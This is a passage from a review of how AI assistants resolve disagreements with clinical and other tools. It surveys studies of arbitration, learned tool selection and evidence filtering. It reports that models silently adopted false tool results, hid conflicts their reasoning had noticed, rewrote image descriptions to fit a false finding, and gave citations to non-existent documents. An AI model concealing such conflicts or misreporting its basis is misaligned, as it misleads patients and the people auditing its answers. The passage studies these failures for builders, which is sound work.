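| Tool right | 76 (62%) | 50 (71%) |
| Assistant right | 46 (38%) | 20 (29%) |
| Errors left if the assistant always defers | 50 | 50 |
| Errors left after perfect arbitration | 4 | 30 |
| Wrong answers when the two agree | 4 of 878 (0.5%) | 30 of 930 (3.2%) |

In the system with 30 shared errors, an answer on which the assistant and the tool agree is about seven times as likely to be wrong as in the other system, and a builder could not detect this from the logs. A builder who looked only at the disagreement rate might prefer this system because its assistant and tool disagree less often.

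Shared errors also make arbitration harder to justify. When the assistant and the tool disagree, an arbitration method beats always deferring to the tool only if it picks the right side more often than the tool is right. The tool is right in 62% of disagreements if errors are independent and 71% if 30 are shared, so a method that picks correctly 65% of the time would do better than deferring in the first case and worse in the second.

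The assistant and the tool can often be wrong on the same questions. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) had seven models answer mathematics, science and general knowledge questions twice, once from memory and once using only tools. GPT-4o, now an old model, was wrong on about 21% of questions from memory and 16% with tools. Both answers were wrong on 13.6% of questions, compared with the roughly 3.5% expected if the errors were independent. Picking the correct answer whenever either one was correct would therefore have lowered the error rate by less than three percentage points compared with always using the tool's answer. Some of the overlap was probably because the same model read the question and operated the tool.

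In 30% of GPT-4o's conflicts, both answers were wrong. That can't happen with a yes/no question, but it can with a dose or a diagnosis, and then choosing between the two answers doesn't help.

### Always taking the same side

Always deferring to the tool is the rule that takes the least effort to apply. It suits a tool that is right in most disagreements and whose errors in the rest are no more harmful than the assistant's errors it corrects. Examples are a calculator doing arithmetic and a database that holds a fact the assistant can't know, such as the result of yesterday's blood test.

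The assistant should keep its own answer when the question is outside the tool's scope or the result doesn't fit what the user said. For the herbal remedies in the earlier example, where the tool was wrong 40% of the time, the assistant would be right in about 88% of disagreements if the errors were independent. But a builder who expects the assistant to be right in nearly every disagreement should usually skip the call, which is useful only if a disagreement leads to a further check.

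Models often adopt false tool results, but they also reject correct ones. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied open models that solve mathematics problems by reasoning in text and running Python code. In one problem, a model had to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached in its own reasoning.

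The team used a language model to sort more than 32,000 solutions. Among the wrong answers, 40% to 60% contained a conflict between the model's reasoning and the code's result, and in more than half of those conflicts the model kept its own reasoning. The team also tested four models on four sets of problems, and in every combination the model ignored a correct result in at least 15% of its errors. These are shares of wrong answers, so they don't show how often a model ignores correct tool results. They are still a good reason not to fix over-trust just by telling an assistant to be suspicious of its tools.

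Xu and colleagues' remedy, adaptive tool trust calibration, scores how confidently the model wrote its code. At each token, the system takes the highest probability the model gave to any option, then combines these with a geometric mean, an average that a few low values pull down sharply. If the score is at least 0.96, the system inserts a sentence telling the model to believe the code's result. Otherwise, it tells the model to reconsider the code or the reasoning.

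Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points in eight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Any threshold from 0.93 to 0.98 worked well. But the gains were uneven. For example, about two-thirds of SimpleTIR-7B's improvement came from one of the five benchmarks.

The method makes sense for code because Python does exactly what the code specifies, so a wrong result usually means the code is wrong. The model's uncertainty while writing the code can help identify such errors. An X-ray classifier, however, can return a wrong finding even when the request is correct. A model could also misread the unit and enter 137 kg for the woman on rivaroxaban with complete confidence.

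A newer model, Qwen3.7-Plus, also kept wrong answers in a different field. In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026), it used tools to find the causes of software faults, and it had considered the true cause in 84–95% of the cases it got wrong. One tool gathered observations supporting whichever cause the model proposed, and when that cause was wrong, the model kept it 83% of the time. The tool's design was partly responsible. An assistant trying to settle a dispute should look for evidence that would distinguish between the two answers, such as the unit of the patient's weight.

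Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o kept its own answer in about 42% of conflicts where the tool was right, and followed the tool in about 42% of conflicts where its own answer was right.

### Using each side's record

If neither side is always better, the assistant can follow whichever has the better record on similar questions. That record has to be quite specific. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 drug pairs are dangerous together and that each side's error rate is the same for dangerous and safe pairs. The 122 independent disagreements then split as follows.

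| Assistant's answer | Tool's answer | Questions | Pairs that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Safe | 73 | 4.6 (6%) |
| Safe | Dangerous | 49 | 7.6 (16%) |

The tool is right in 62% of disagreements, but less than one time in six when it alone warns of danger. Whether the assistant should follow it depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous pair than to give a needless warning. If a missed danger is ten times as bad, a warning is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, so the assistant should follow the tool in both rows. If it is twenty times as bad, the cut-off drops to about 5%, and the assistant should warn whenever either it or the tool finds danger.

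A tool's record at one hospital may also not hold at another. In *Mind the Tool Failures*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested six tools that look for disease on chest X-rays. A rule that used the best tool for each disease got about 80% right on test images from the two collections that supplied the training data. On a separate pneumonia collection, it got 49% right, while a simple majority vote got 74.5%. A builder should therefore compile the record from cases like the ones the assistant will see, and keep updating it.

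### Learning which tool to trust

A model can also learn the record by trial and error. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (Huai, Yang and Li, 2026) presents TEA-CXA, an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Its two tools, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B, are medical models that read images and reply in text.

During training, the agent attempts each question several times. When the tools conflict, its instructions are to pick one at random. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1, and correctly formatted tool calls and answers earn 0.1 each. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat attempts that scored above the average for that question. The researchers need the right answers, but nobody has to label which tool is good at what.

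TEA-CXA got 73.8% of 618 questions right, compared with 70.2% for Lingshu and 66.7% for MedGemma. When the tools disagreed and one was right, TEA-CXA picked the right one 63.8% of the time, compared with 54.0% for an untrained agent with the same tools. In one published example, the untrained agent wrongly followed Lingshu, probably because Lingshu's explanation was more detailed.

The gain looks smaller when compared with always deferring to the better tool. The published percentages imply 174 conflicts in which only one tool was right. Lingshu was right in 98 of them, and TEA-CXA chose correctly in 111, only 13 more. On the largest of the three question sets, where the tools were almost equally accurate, TEA-CXA was right in 56% of conflicts, not much better than chance. Both tools were wrong on about one question in six, and choosing between them can't produce a correct answer to those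 questions.

Huai and colleagues trained and tested the agent on different questions from the same benchmark, so what it learned may not hold outside that benchmark. Adding or upgrading a tool would probably require more training. *EATS* (2026) instead describes an agent that keeps records of past tool use and looks up similar cases before it chooses a tool. This agent may be easier to update, since a builder can add new cases to its records.

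### Choosing case by case

The more tools an assistant has, the more it might gain from choosing well. Gan and colleagues measure this possible gain as the gap between the best single tool and an ideal selector that makes the best use of all the tools on every case. In the drug example, the gap is 46 errors when the assistant's and the tool's errors are independent, and 20 when they share 30 errors.

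Their system, CSRL, trains a general model with 7 billion parameters to call several of the six X-ray tools and then state its own probability that the disease is present. The main reward is

1 − (stated probability − truth)²

where the truth is 1 if the disease is there and 0 if it isn't. The model earns an extra 0.1 for correctly overruling the majority of the tools it called, and loses 0.1 for overruling a majority that was right. Training also uses more of the cases that split the tools, because a model can't learn whom to believe from cases on which they all agree.

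Across six collections of X-rays, CSRL averaged 82.2% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for the best single tool. A majority vote scored 77.6% if a tie counted as no disease, but 70.9% if a tie counted as disease. The choice of tie rule therefore affected accuracy more than replacing the better vote with CSRL did. On one of the two collections that supplied training data, CSRL scored 81.0% and the best tool alone scored 80.8%, so the extra calls improved accuracy very little there.

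Using only a few tools per case gave most of the benefit. On three of the chest X-ray collections, accuracy was 70.3% with a limit of one tool per case, 77.6% with a limit of three, and 77.8% with the full system. The researchers gave little weight in training to cases where every tool was wrong, since a selector has no right answer to choose in those cases. All the results come from existing collections, and the system was not tested in a clinic.

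This is too elaborate for an assistant with a single tool. It makes more sense when several imperfect tools answer the same question but make different errors, and the builder has thousands of labelled cases.

### Asking for a third opinion

Arbitration by a third reader reduced errors among pathologists and radiologists, and an assistant can also consult a third adviser. If it does so only when it and the tool disagree, it makes 122 extra calls instead of 1,000 in the drug example with independent errors. If the third adviser is right 92% of the time, independently of the other two, about 14 errors remain instead of 50.

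Another language model is unlikely to be that independent. If it repeats half of the assistant's 76 unshared errors and gets 8% of the other 46 disputes wrong, about 46 errors remain. Deferring to the tool would leave only slightly more errors and require no extra calls.

There is good evidence that language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so switching to a better model may not make the errors more independent.

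Adding more models doesn't reliably settle a disagreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of those answers were presumably lucky guesses. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

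A third opinion is therefore most useful when it comes from a different kind of source. For the woman on rivaroxaban, a cystatin C blood test would give more information about her kidneys than a second chatbot would.

### HetMedAgent

*Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents HetMedAgent, a system for heart patients that combines evidence weights with a rule for calling a doctor. A general model, GPT-4o in the main tests, sends echocardiogram reports (from ultrasound scans of the heart) to one specialist model and ECG images to another. Each specialist returns a written finding and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

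The system then turns each finding into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar the findings are on a scale from −1 to 1. Each specialist gets a conflict score:

conflict = 1 − average of (1 + similarity to another specialist's finding) ÷ 2

Findings with identical embeddings score 0 and completely opposite ones score 1. The next step gives each specialist a weight, which is its share of the total after the system calculates this product for every specialist:

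confidence × (1 − conflict)

Suppose the echocardiogram specialist has a confidence of 0.9, the ECG specialist has 0.6, and their findings have a similarity of 0.4. The conflict score is 0.3 for both. Multiplying each confidence by one minus the conflict score gives 0.63 and 0.42, and dividing each product by their sum gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4. GPT-4o receives both findings with their weights and produces a decision with step-by-step reasoning.

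Finally, the system decides whether a clinician should review the case:

uncertainty = [(1 − highest confidence) + average conflict + incoherence] ÷ 3

Incoherence is 1 minus the average similarity between consecutive reasoning steps. A clinician reviews the case if the uncertainty is above a threshold, which starts at 0.5. The threshold rises by 0.001 each time the clinician accepts the system's decision and falls by 0.001 each time the clinician changes the decision.

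Wang and colleagues tested HetMedAgent on 613 cases. It predicted whether a patient would enter hospital with heart disease within 180 days, whether the cause would be heart failure, and whether the stay would be long. The table gives the average AUROC for the three predictions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Set-up | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.671 |
| With the ECG specialist | 0.734 |
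| With the echocardiogram specialist | 0.752 |
| With both specialists, no weights | 0.777 |
| With both specialists and their weights | 0.798 |
| With both specialists and the weights swapped | 0.758 |

Most of the improvement came from the specialists' findings, and the weights added about two points. Swapping the weights made the average worse, so they did affect GPT-4o's answers. But for length of stay, swapped weights did almost as well as the correct ones (0.725 against 0.727) and better than no weights (0.704), which is hard to explain if the weights identify the more reliable specialist. GPT-4o is also well out of date, and a current model might gain less from the specialists.

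With the fixed threshold, the system sent 114 cases (18.6%) to a clinician. With the adjustable one it sent 97, and the cases it kept were easier. Its F1 score for predicting admission was 0.89 on the cases it kept and 0.54 on those it sent. But the clinician was simulated, using the correct answers as feedback. The test therefore shows that the system can identify cases where it is less accurate, but not that a doctor would do better on them. The threshold also changes only in response to reviewed cases, so a confident mistake that no clinician sees never lowers it.

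The conflict score has three limitations. With only two specialists, both always have the same score, so it cancels out and the weights depend only on their confidence. The score also compares specialists only with each other, not with the general model, so it can't detect a disagreement between an assistant and its only tool. Finally, an echocardiogram and an ECG measure different things, so the software may rate "normal pumping" and "irregular rhythm" as dissimilar even when both are true of the same patient.

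The uncertainty formula can miss a contradiction. Suppose both specialists have a confidence of 0.95, their findings are completely opposite, and GPT-4o writes a fairly smooth explanation with an incoherence of 0.3. The uncertainty is then (0.05 + 1 + 0.3) ÷ 3, or 0.45, which is below the threshold, so no clinician reviews the case. A builder who copies this design should add a rule that sends any serious contradiction for review.

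The confidence score is a weak measure of reliability. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the words in the specialist model's output, so it measures how predictable the wording was. An ECG model trained on thousands of reports containing "sinus rhythm, no acute changes" can produce that phrase with high confidence for a tracing that shows a heart attack. A correct but unusual finding might score low because there are several ways to phrase it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't capture clinical correctness.

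Confidence scores from two separately trained models may not be comparable. A score of 0.9 could mean that one model is right 95% of the time and the other 70%. A builder can check this by grouping each model's past answers by score and counting how many in each group were right. These measured accuracy rates are a better basis for weighting the two models' answers than the raw scores.

### Judging evidence outside the answering model

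In the systems described so far, the model that gives the final answer also sees every tool result, including the bad ones. *Not All Evidence Is Admissible* (Zhang, Catalano and colleagues, 2026) instead has a separate checker judge the results. The paper calls this evidence governance and compares it to a judge deciding what evidence a jury may hear.

Each tool's result goes on a card with the evidence behind it. For glaucoma screening, three tools outline the optic disc and the cup at its centre on a photograph of the eye, and each card shows the outline over the photograph and the resulting cup-to-disc ratio. A checking model sees the photograph and the cards but not the answering model's tentative answer, so it can't favour cards that support that answer. It admits or rejects each card, and the answering model sees only the admitted ones. Both roles use the same small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B,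 without extra training.

Giving the answering model all three cards turned 178 of its correct answers on 400 eye photographs into wrong ones. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy for eyes with glaucoma and for eyes without it) hardly changed, so the cards must also have corrected other answers, probably by making the model diagnose glaucoma more often.

| Cards the answering model sees | Glaucoma (balanced accuracy) | Pneumonia on X-rays (balanced accuracy) | Medical questions (% correct) |
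|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.636 | 0.676 | 65.0 |
| All | 0.627 | 0.821 | 72.3 |
| The same number as the checker admits, at random | 0.637 | 0.803 | 71.8 |
| Those the checker admits | 0.730 | 0.837 | 72.9 |

The comparison with random selection matters because a filter could help just by giving the model less to read. The checker beat random selection on all three tasks. But its advantage over admitting everything was large only for glaucoma, where the tools were often wrong. For medical questions, that advantage was about half a percentage point, which may not be worth the extra step.

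The checker accepted most of the correct outlines and about one in five of the wrong ones. It was less accurate when given the cards without the original photograph. The method therefore suits tools whose results a checker can compare with the input. For instance, it could compare a calculator's "137 kg" with the patient's "137 pounds". If a drug tool returns only "safe to combine", the checker has nothing to compare, so a builder should have such tools return the passage they relied on.

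When the same model answers a question and checks the answer, it may miss the same errors both times. Zhang and colleagues do at least have the checker use conflicts between cards only to decide where to look, since tools can agree and still be wrong.

### Showing the conflict to a person

Some disagreements should go to a person, especially when the person has information that neither system has or when the choice depends on what the patient wants. Referring the decision to a person is also the honest course when experts disagree, as they do about kidney equations. But the person has to choose correctly more often than the tool does when the two systems disagree, and the health workers in Nigeria adopted harmful suggestions nearly as often as helpful ones.

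Reviewing every disagreement can also be a lot of work. At three minutes each, the 122 disagreements in 1,000 questions would take a pharmacist about six hours. An assistant should therefore settle minor differences itself and send the pharmacist only those that would change care.

Models don't reliably mention a conflict on their own. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin et al., 2026) gave five small open models factual questions and tool results that were sometimes wrong. Two annotators read 120 responses to wrong results and found none that mentioned that the tool had contradicted the model's own answer. In a separate exercise with 100 conflicts, the annotators generally preferred responses that stated the disagreement. Both annotators had helped write the paper, so this is only weak evidence of what users want.

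Instructions alone may not fix the problem. When Varlamov and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B that it could flag a disagreement and withhold its answer, it followed a correct tool in 24% of cases, down from 88%. Larger models may handle the instruction better. A more dependable approach is for the application to compare the assistant's saved answer with the tool's result and display any important difference.

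A useful message explains why the answers differ. For the woman on rivaroxaban, it would say that the two doses come from different equations for estimating kidney function. She can confirm her weight, but she shouldn't have to choose the equation, so the message should also go to her prescriber.

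## Whether tool use removes dangerous errors or hides them

A tool can reduce an assistant's mistakes but make the remaining ones harder to notice. If an assistant tells the woman on rivaroxaban that 20 mg looks right, she might ask how it worked that out, but she probably won't if it says a dosing calculator confirmed the dose. Several research teams have measured how much tools reduce mistakes. Research on whether tools hide mistakes is newer, and most of it comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave AI systems false results.

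### The same model with and without tools

The gains are clearest for calculations. In *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, ChatGPT gave wrong answers in about a third of trials across 48 medical calculations. In a further 10,000 trials, models could look up reference text, run code or use a calculator written for the task. The calculators helped most, reducing wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based models and from 88% to 16% for LLaMA-based ones. A review, *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, reports that AgentMD, a system that chooses and applies clinical risk calculators, scored 87.7% on a test where GPT-4 alone scored 40.9%.

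Today's models make fewer arithmetic mistakes, so they have less to gain from calculators. These tests also counted every wrong answer equally, whether or not it would have changed a patient's treatment. The calculators themselves can also be wrong. *AgentMD* describes a language model that wrote more than 2,000 of them from the abstracts of research papers. In a sample of 100, they passed 91.6% of the tests of their code.

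The best-known comparison on whole cases is by Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*. They gave GPT-4 cancer tools, including models that predict mutations from tissue slides, a program that outlines tumours on scans, a database of cancer mutations, web search and about 6,800 medical documents. Experts listed 109 points that good answers to 20 simulated cases should contain. GPT-4 alone included 30.3% of them, and GPT-4 with the tools included 87.2%.

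Much of that gap reflects access to information. In one case, the agent outlined a tumour on two scans and used a calculator to work out that it had grown by a factor of 2.14. GPT-4 alone had no means of measuring it. Sometimes GPT-4 said it could not solve the case and offered hypothetical answers, a failure any doctor would notice.

The experts also judged 6 of the agent's 245 statements potentially harmful and another 16 wrong but not harmful. Nearly a third of the 20 patients could have received a potentially harmful statement. But the experts did not rate GPT-4's unaided answers for harm, so the study can't show whether the tools made the advice safer. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a 2026 review, treats the results as evidence of technical feasibility, not clinical effectiveness, which seems right.

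*Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) found that tools had mixed effects. The study used the records of 72 patients at a Brazilian clinic and tested each model in up to seven set-ups. These ranged from the model alone, through the model with web or PubMed search, to a team of AI agents with a separate fact-checker. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 0.594 out of 1, in the most elaborate set-up, where the main agent created its own helpers. That set-up changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of the tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, did worse with search than without it.

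The scoring also makes dangerous errors hard to see. Each case had about 16 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points, and the score is the net points earned divided by what a perfect answer would earn. If a perfect answer would earn 100 points, an answer that earns 60 and does nothing harmful scores 0.60, and so does one that earns 70 but loses 10 for recommending a dangerous drug. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the criteria from the oncologists' real decisions and was also one of the models tested, so some of its mistakes could have affected the marking.

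One oncologist then spent almost 16 hours checking ten answers that Gemini 3.5 Flash had produced in the most elaborate set-up, and found 75 errors, including 15 wrong or imprecise recommendations and 12 missing ones. In another 17 places, the recommendation was right but the reason was wrong. Almeida and colleagues did not repeat the check for answers written without tools, and they call for future benchmarks to assess potential harm.

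*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) also found modest gains when it compared OpenManus, a general-purpose agent system, with Llama-4, the model inside it. On hard medical questions, accuracy rose from 23.2% to 30.3%, but the agent used about 100 times as many tokens. In simulated consultations, the best version of OpenManus scored 60.3% against Llama-4's 51.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The system's own safeguards filtered out 89.9% of hallucinations, but hallucinations remained common, and those that remained had passed the system's checks.

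MIRA, a later system from Ferber's group, has the most detailed safety check. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) let it manage emergency cases in a simulated hospital record system, where it could order tests, prescribe drugs and admit patients. It correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases, compared with 78.1% for board-certified doctors working under the same conditions.

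A doctor reviewed MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients without knowing whether MIRA or a physician had written them, and found no severe drug interactions, no doses unsuited to the patient's kidney function, and no allergy mismatches. In a separate test with 80 cases, MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed admission and nine who didn't. These are the right things to count, but the numbers are small. Even if the true rate of severe interactions were about 5%, a review of 56 patients could find none. The reviewer also rated some cases only "likely safe", meaning that nothing in the record contradicted the prescription. Because the comparison was with doctors, it can't show what the tools contributed.

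| Study | Same model with and without tools? | Effect on average performance | Were dangerous errors counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* | Yes | Large gain | No, all wrong answers counted equally |
| Ferber and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Large gain | Only with tools |
| Almeida and colleagues | Yes | Mixed | No; one doctor counted errors in ten answers, all with tools |
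| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Small gain, often within chance | No, but they counted hallucinations |
| Ferber and colleagues, 2026 | No, compared with doctors | – | Yes, in small samples |

None of the five compared dangerous errors in the same model with and without tools. The NOHARM benchmark counted severe errors, but it compared different products.

### What agents do with false results

All these studies used tools that mostly worked. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models three tools and altered what the tools returned, to test what happens when a tool gives false but plausible answers.

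In the web search test, the models answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a false answer, such as naming Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one. In the sub-agent test, a second language model did part of the work of summarising papers and novels, and its report on each document contained one false claim. In its report on the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, the false claim was that the design relied on convolution instead of attention. In the code test, the models solved 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and also reversed the sign in half the problems. A 30% error would turn the rivaroxaban patient's clearance of 45 into 58.5 and move her across the dosing cut-off.

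The team measured how often a model put the false content in its final answer (adoption) and how often it did this on items it had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts (override). An override is a commission error.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adopted the false content | Gave up a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
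| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is the most important, because adopting a tool's answer is often sensible. A model with no information about who won last week's election should rely on its search results. But all 14 models had correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after a false search result.

Models differed most in how they handled false results from code. GPT-5.4 nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems by itself but gave up 60.2% of its correct answers when code returned a false result. Muse Glimmer gave up only 4.7%, but 59.1% when the false result came from a search. A model that rejects false results from one kind of tool may therefore still accept them from another.

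Models adopted absurd results less often. When search results gave an answer that belonged to a different question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, models adopted it 12.6% of the time. When code output was off by more than 100%, they still adopted it in 24.5% of cases.

Mistakes also carried over from one tool to the next. Six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. They solved more than 98% of the tasks when both tools returned correct results, and 20% to 26% when both returned false ones.

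The 14 models included few of the most capable ones, so Yang and colleagues also gave four frontier models 90 of the search questions.

| Model | Adopted the false answer | Gave up a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These models did better than the average of the other 14, but they still lost more than a third of the correct answers they had given without search. The estimates are rough. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5 runs from 14% to 55%, and a question counted as known if the model answered it correctly just once without search. More capable models have also been released since.

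The search experiment is harsher than searching the real web. Every set of results contained the false answer and none contained the true one, so an agent that searched again found more support for the false answer. On the real web, it would usually find some pages that disagreed. In the code experiment, models were told to use the tool, which may have made them more likely to accept its output. The percentages measure what happens once a tool is wrong, not how often tools are wrong.

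### How rarely the agents warned anyone

Agents that adopted false search or code results warned the user in 4.2% of their final answers. Most of the warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which warned the user in about half of its affected search answers. Excluding Muse Glimmer, the rate was 1.5%.

Models sometimes failed to warn users even when they appeared to have detected a problem. Most models made more tool calls when the code results were false, which suggests that they detected an error. Two Qwen models also exposed their full reasoning, which mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the cases where they adopted a false code result, and the correct number in 73% and 64%. One of them never warned the user in its 355 affected answers, and the other gave a warning in 12 of 173.

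The figures for noticed conflicts are somewhat inflated because they also count remarks about rounding or formatting. For the GPT and Gemini models, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, and often there was no summary. The finding about the Qwen models is still striking because their reasoning often contained the right answer, but the final message gave readers no reason to doubt the wrong one.

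### False findings about medical images

Roy and colleagues ran a small pilot on radiology images in August 2026. Four Claude models answered 20 yes/no questions from the image alone. The researchers then supplied a finding that contradicted the correct answer and asked again. In one condition, the finding came from an image-analysis tool that the model could choose to call, and in the other it was a quoted sentence attributed to a radiologist. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer.

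| Model | Correct first answers | Gave up after the tool's finding | Gave up after the "radiologist's" finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 7.7% | 76.9% |

Newer models appear much better at resisting a bad tool partly because they don't always use it. Claude Sonnet 5 called the tool in only 8 of its 15 cases, and the researchers counted the other seven as resistance even though the model never saw the false finding. It gave up its answer in three of the eight cases (37.5%) where it did call the tool. Claude Opus 5 gave the same answer whether the tool's finding was true or false in 16 of 18 cases, so it seems to have ignored the tool more than judged it. Ignoring a tool prevents the model from being misled, but it also loses the benefit of correct findings,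 and models that distrust correct tools make errors as a result. Opus 5 also had the lowest accuracy from the images alone, at 72.2%, so a correct tool could have helped it.

The experiment can't show that the models defer to doctors more than to software, because the two conditions differed in more than the name of the source. The tool's finding came as structured data after a request, while the radiologist's came as prose that the model could not avoid. Roy and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest two further tests, one with a machine's finding delivered as prose and one with a radiologist's finding delivered through a tool.

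The pilot has other limits. Its 7.7% is one case out of 13, and it stopped after 20 of the 251 planned questions. The "tool" output was the correct answer reversed, all four models came from one company, and their reasoning settings differed. The exact rates are therefore unreliable, but the general direction is believable, since no model in any case rejected the radiologist's sentence but accepted the tool's output.

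The models' written reasons may matter more than the rates. Another model checked each reason for any mention of a disagreement with the supplied finding, though no person checked its labels. Eleven combinations of model and condition had commission errors. In ten of them, none of the reasons given for those errors mentioned a disagreement, and in the other, two of 13 did. This may partly reflect the format, since the reasons were short and nobody asked the models to report a conflict. But in many real applications, models are also asked for a short reason and never asked about conflicts.

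### Verification prompts and reliability labels

The simplest remedy is an instruction to the model. Yang and colleagues tried three on six models: compare tool results with its own knowledge ("compare"), check conflicting results with further tool calls ("verify"), and report conflicts and explain its answer ("disclose").

| Instruction | Search: adopted false / correct with good tool | Sub-agent: adopted false / correct with good tool | Code: adopted false / correct with good tool |
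|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

"Compare" reduced adoption of false results most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made models doubt correct results. "Verify" did not have this drawback, and Yang and colleagues recommend it as a starting point, although models still adopted 70% of the false search results.

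The small gain for search makes sense because verifying meant running another search, which returned equally false results. In the code test, an agent could have exposed the fault by asking the tool for 1 + 1. A verification prompt is likely to help most when the agent can check the tool's output against something independent, such as the patient's own message.

In the imaging pilot, an instruction to check automated findings against the image lowered commission errors from 83.3% to 50.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 42.9% to 21.4% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 20.0% to zero for Sonnet 5. With so few cases, none of the reductions was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The instruction did not improve the models' written reasons. In the remaining errors, the models never mentioned the conflict between the automated finding and the image, and always cited the image as their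 basis. Adding such an instruction may therefore reduce errors but make the explanations for those that remain even more convincing.

Reliability labels had a smaller effect. The researchers labelled the false search results and told the six models to take the labels into account. The models adopted the false results 75.4% of the time with no label, 70.3% when the label said "Low" reliability and 74.9% when it said "High". Naming the source mattered even less, with adoption at 72.2% for Reuters and 71.1% for X. Someone must also know that a result is unreliable before labelling it, and a company that knows its tool is wrong about a topic would do better to block the result than to label it.

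Training did not easily fix the problem either. The most consistent of four common methods taught models to prefer an answer that resisted the false result over one that adopted it. It reduced adoption by at most 4.7 percentage points, and accuracy with correct search results fell by 1.7 points.

### How an error becomes hidden

When an assistant's own answer differs from a tool's, the final message often contains only the tool's answer, so the reader can't tell that they disagreed. Some agents can report conflicts. In two of the 20 cancer cases in the 2025 study by Ferber and colleagues, the patient's notes and the tools' results disagreed about a mutation, and the agent pointed this out and recommended a further genetic test. The model had both pieces of information in its input, however, and it may be harder for a model to report a conflict with an answer it never wrote down.

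A model's internal activity may contain information about a tool's error even when its answer doesn't reflect it. In three open models, Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity that followed the first code result. The classifiers distinguished true results from altered ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.993. A builder with an open model might use such a classifier as an alarm, but would first need to test it on the errors that real tools make, which are less uniform than numbers multiplied by a fixed factor.

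Models can also give an answer more weight because it carries a tool's name. They adopted false code output 40.2% of the time when it came through the tool, but only 1.8% of the time when the same output was presented as information from the user. The two conditions differed in other ways, including whether the model had a tool to use, but the gap is large. The imaging pilot found the reverse, with more deference to a sentence in the conversation than to a tool. Models may treat a code program as the authority on arithmetic and a radiologist as the authority on images, which could explain the difference, but nobody has tested this directly.

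People are open to the same influence, as studies of automation bias in clinicians show. References add to it, because a busy reader who sees one assumes that someone has checked it. Of the 257 references that the 2025 cancer agent gave, 59 were irrelevant to the statement they were attached to and four contradicted it. The oncologist who checked the ten breast cancer answers found 12 citations that did not support the claim and two to documents that don't exist.

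A third kind of concealment is worse than silence, because the model rewrites its reasons to fit the new answer. In one of Roy and colleagues' cases, Claude Opus 5 first looked at a chest image and correctly wrote that there was "no flattening to suggest hyperinflation" of the lungs. After the false sentence from the radiologist, it described the same image as showing "hyperexpanded lungs with loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour". An auditor who read only the second description would think the model had looked carefully and seen the disease. Claude Haiku 4.5 went further in 40% of its errors with the false tool, giving reasons that did not mention the tool.

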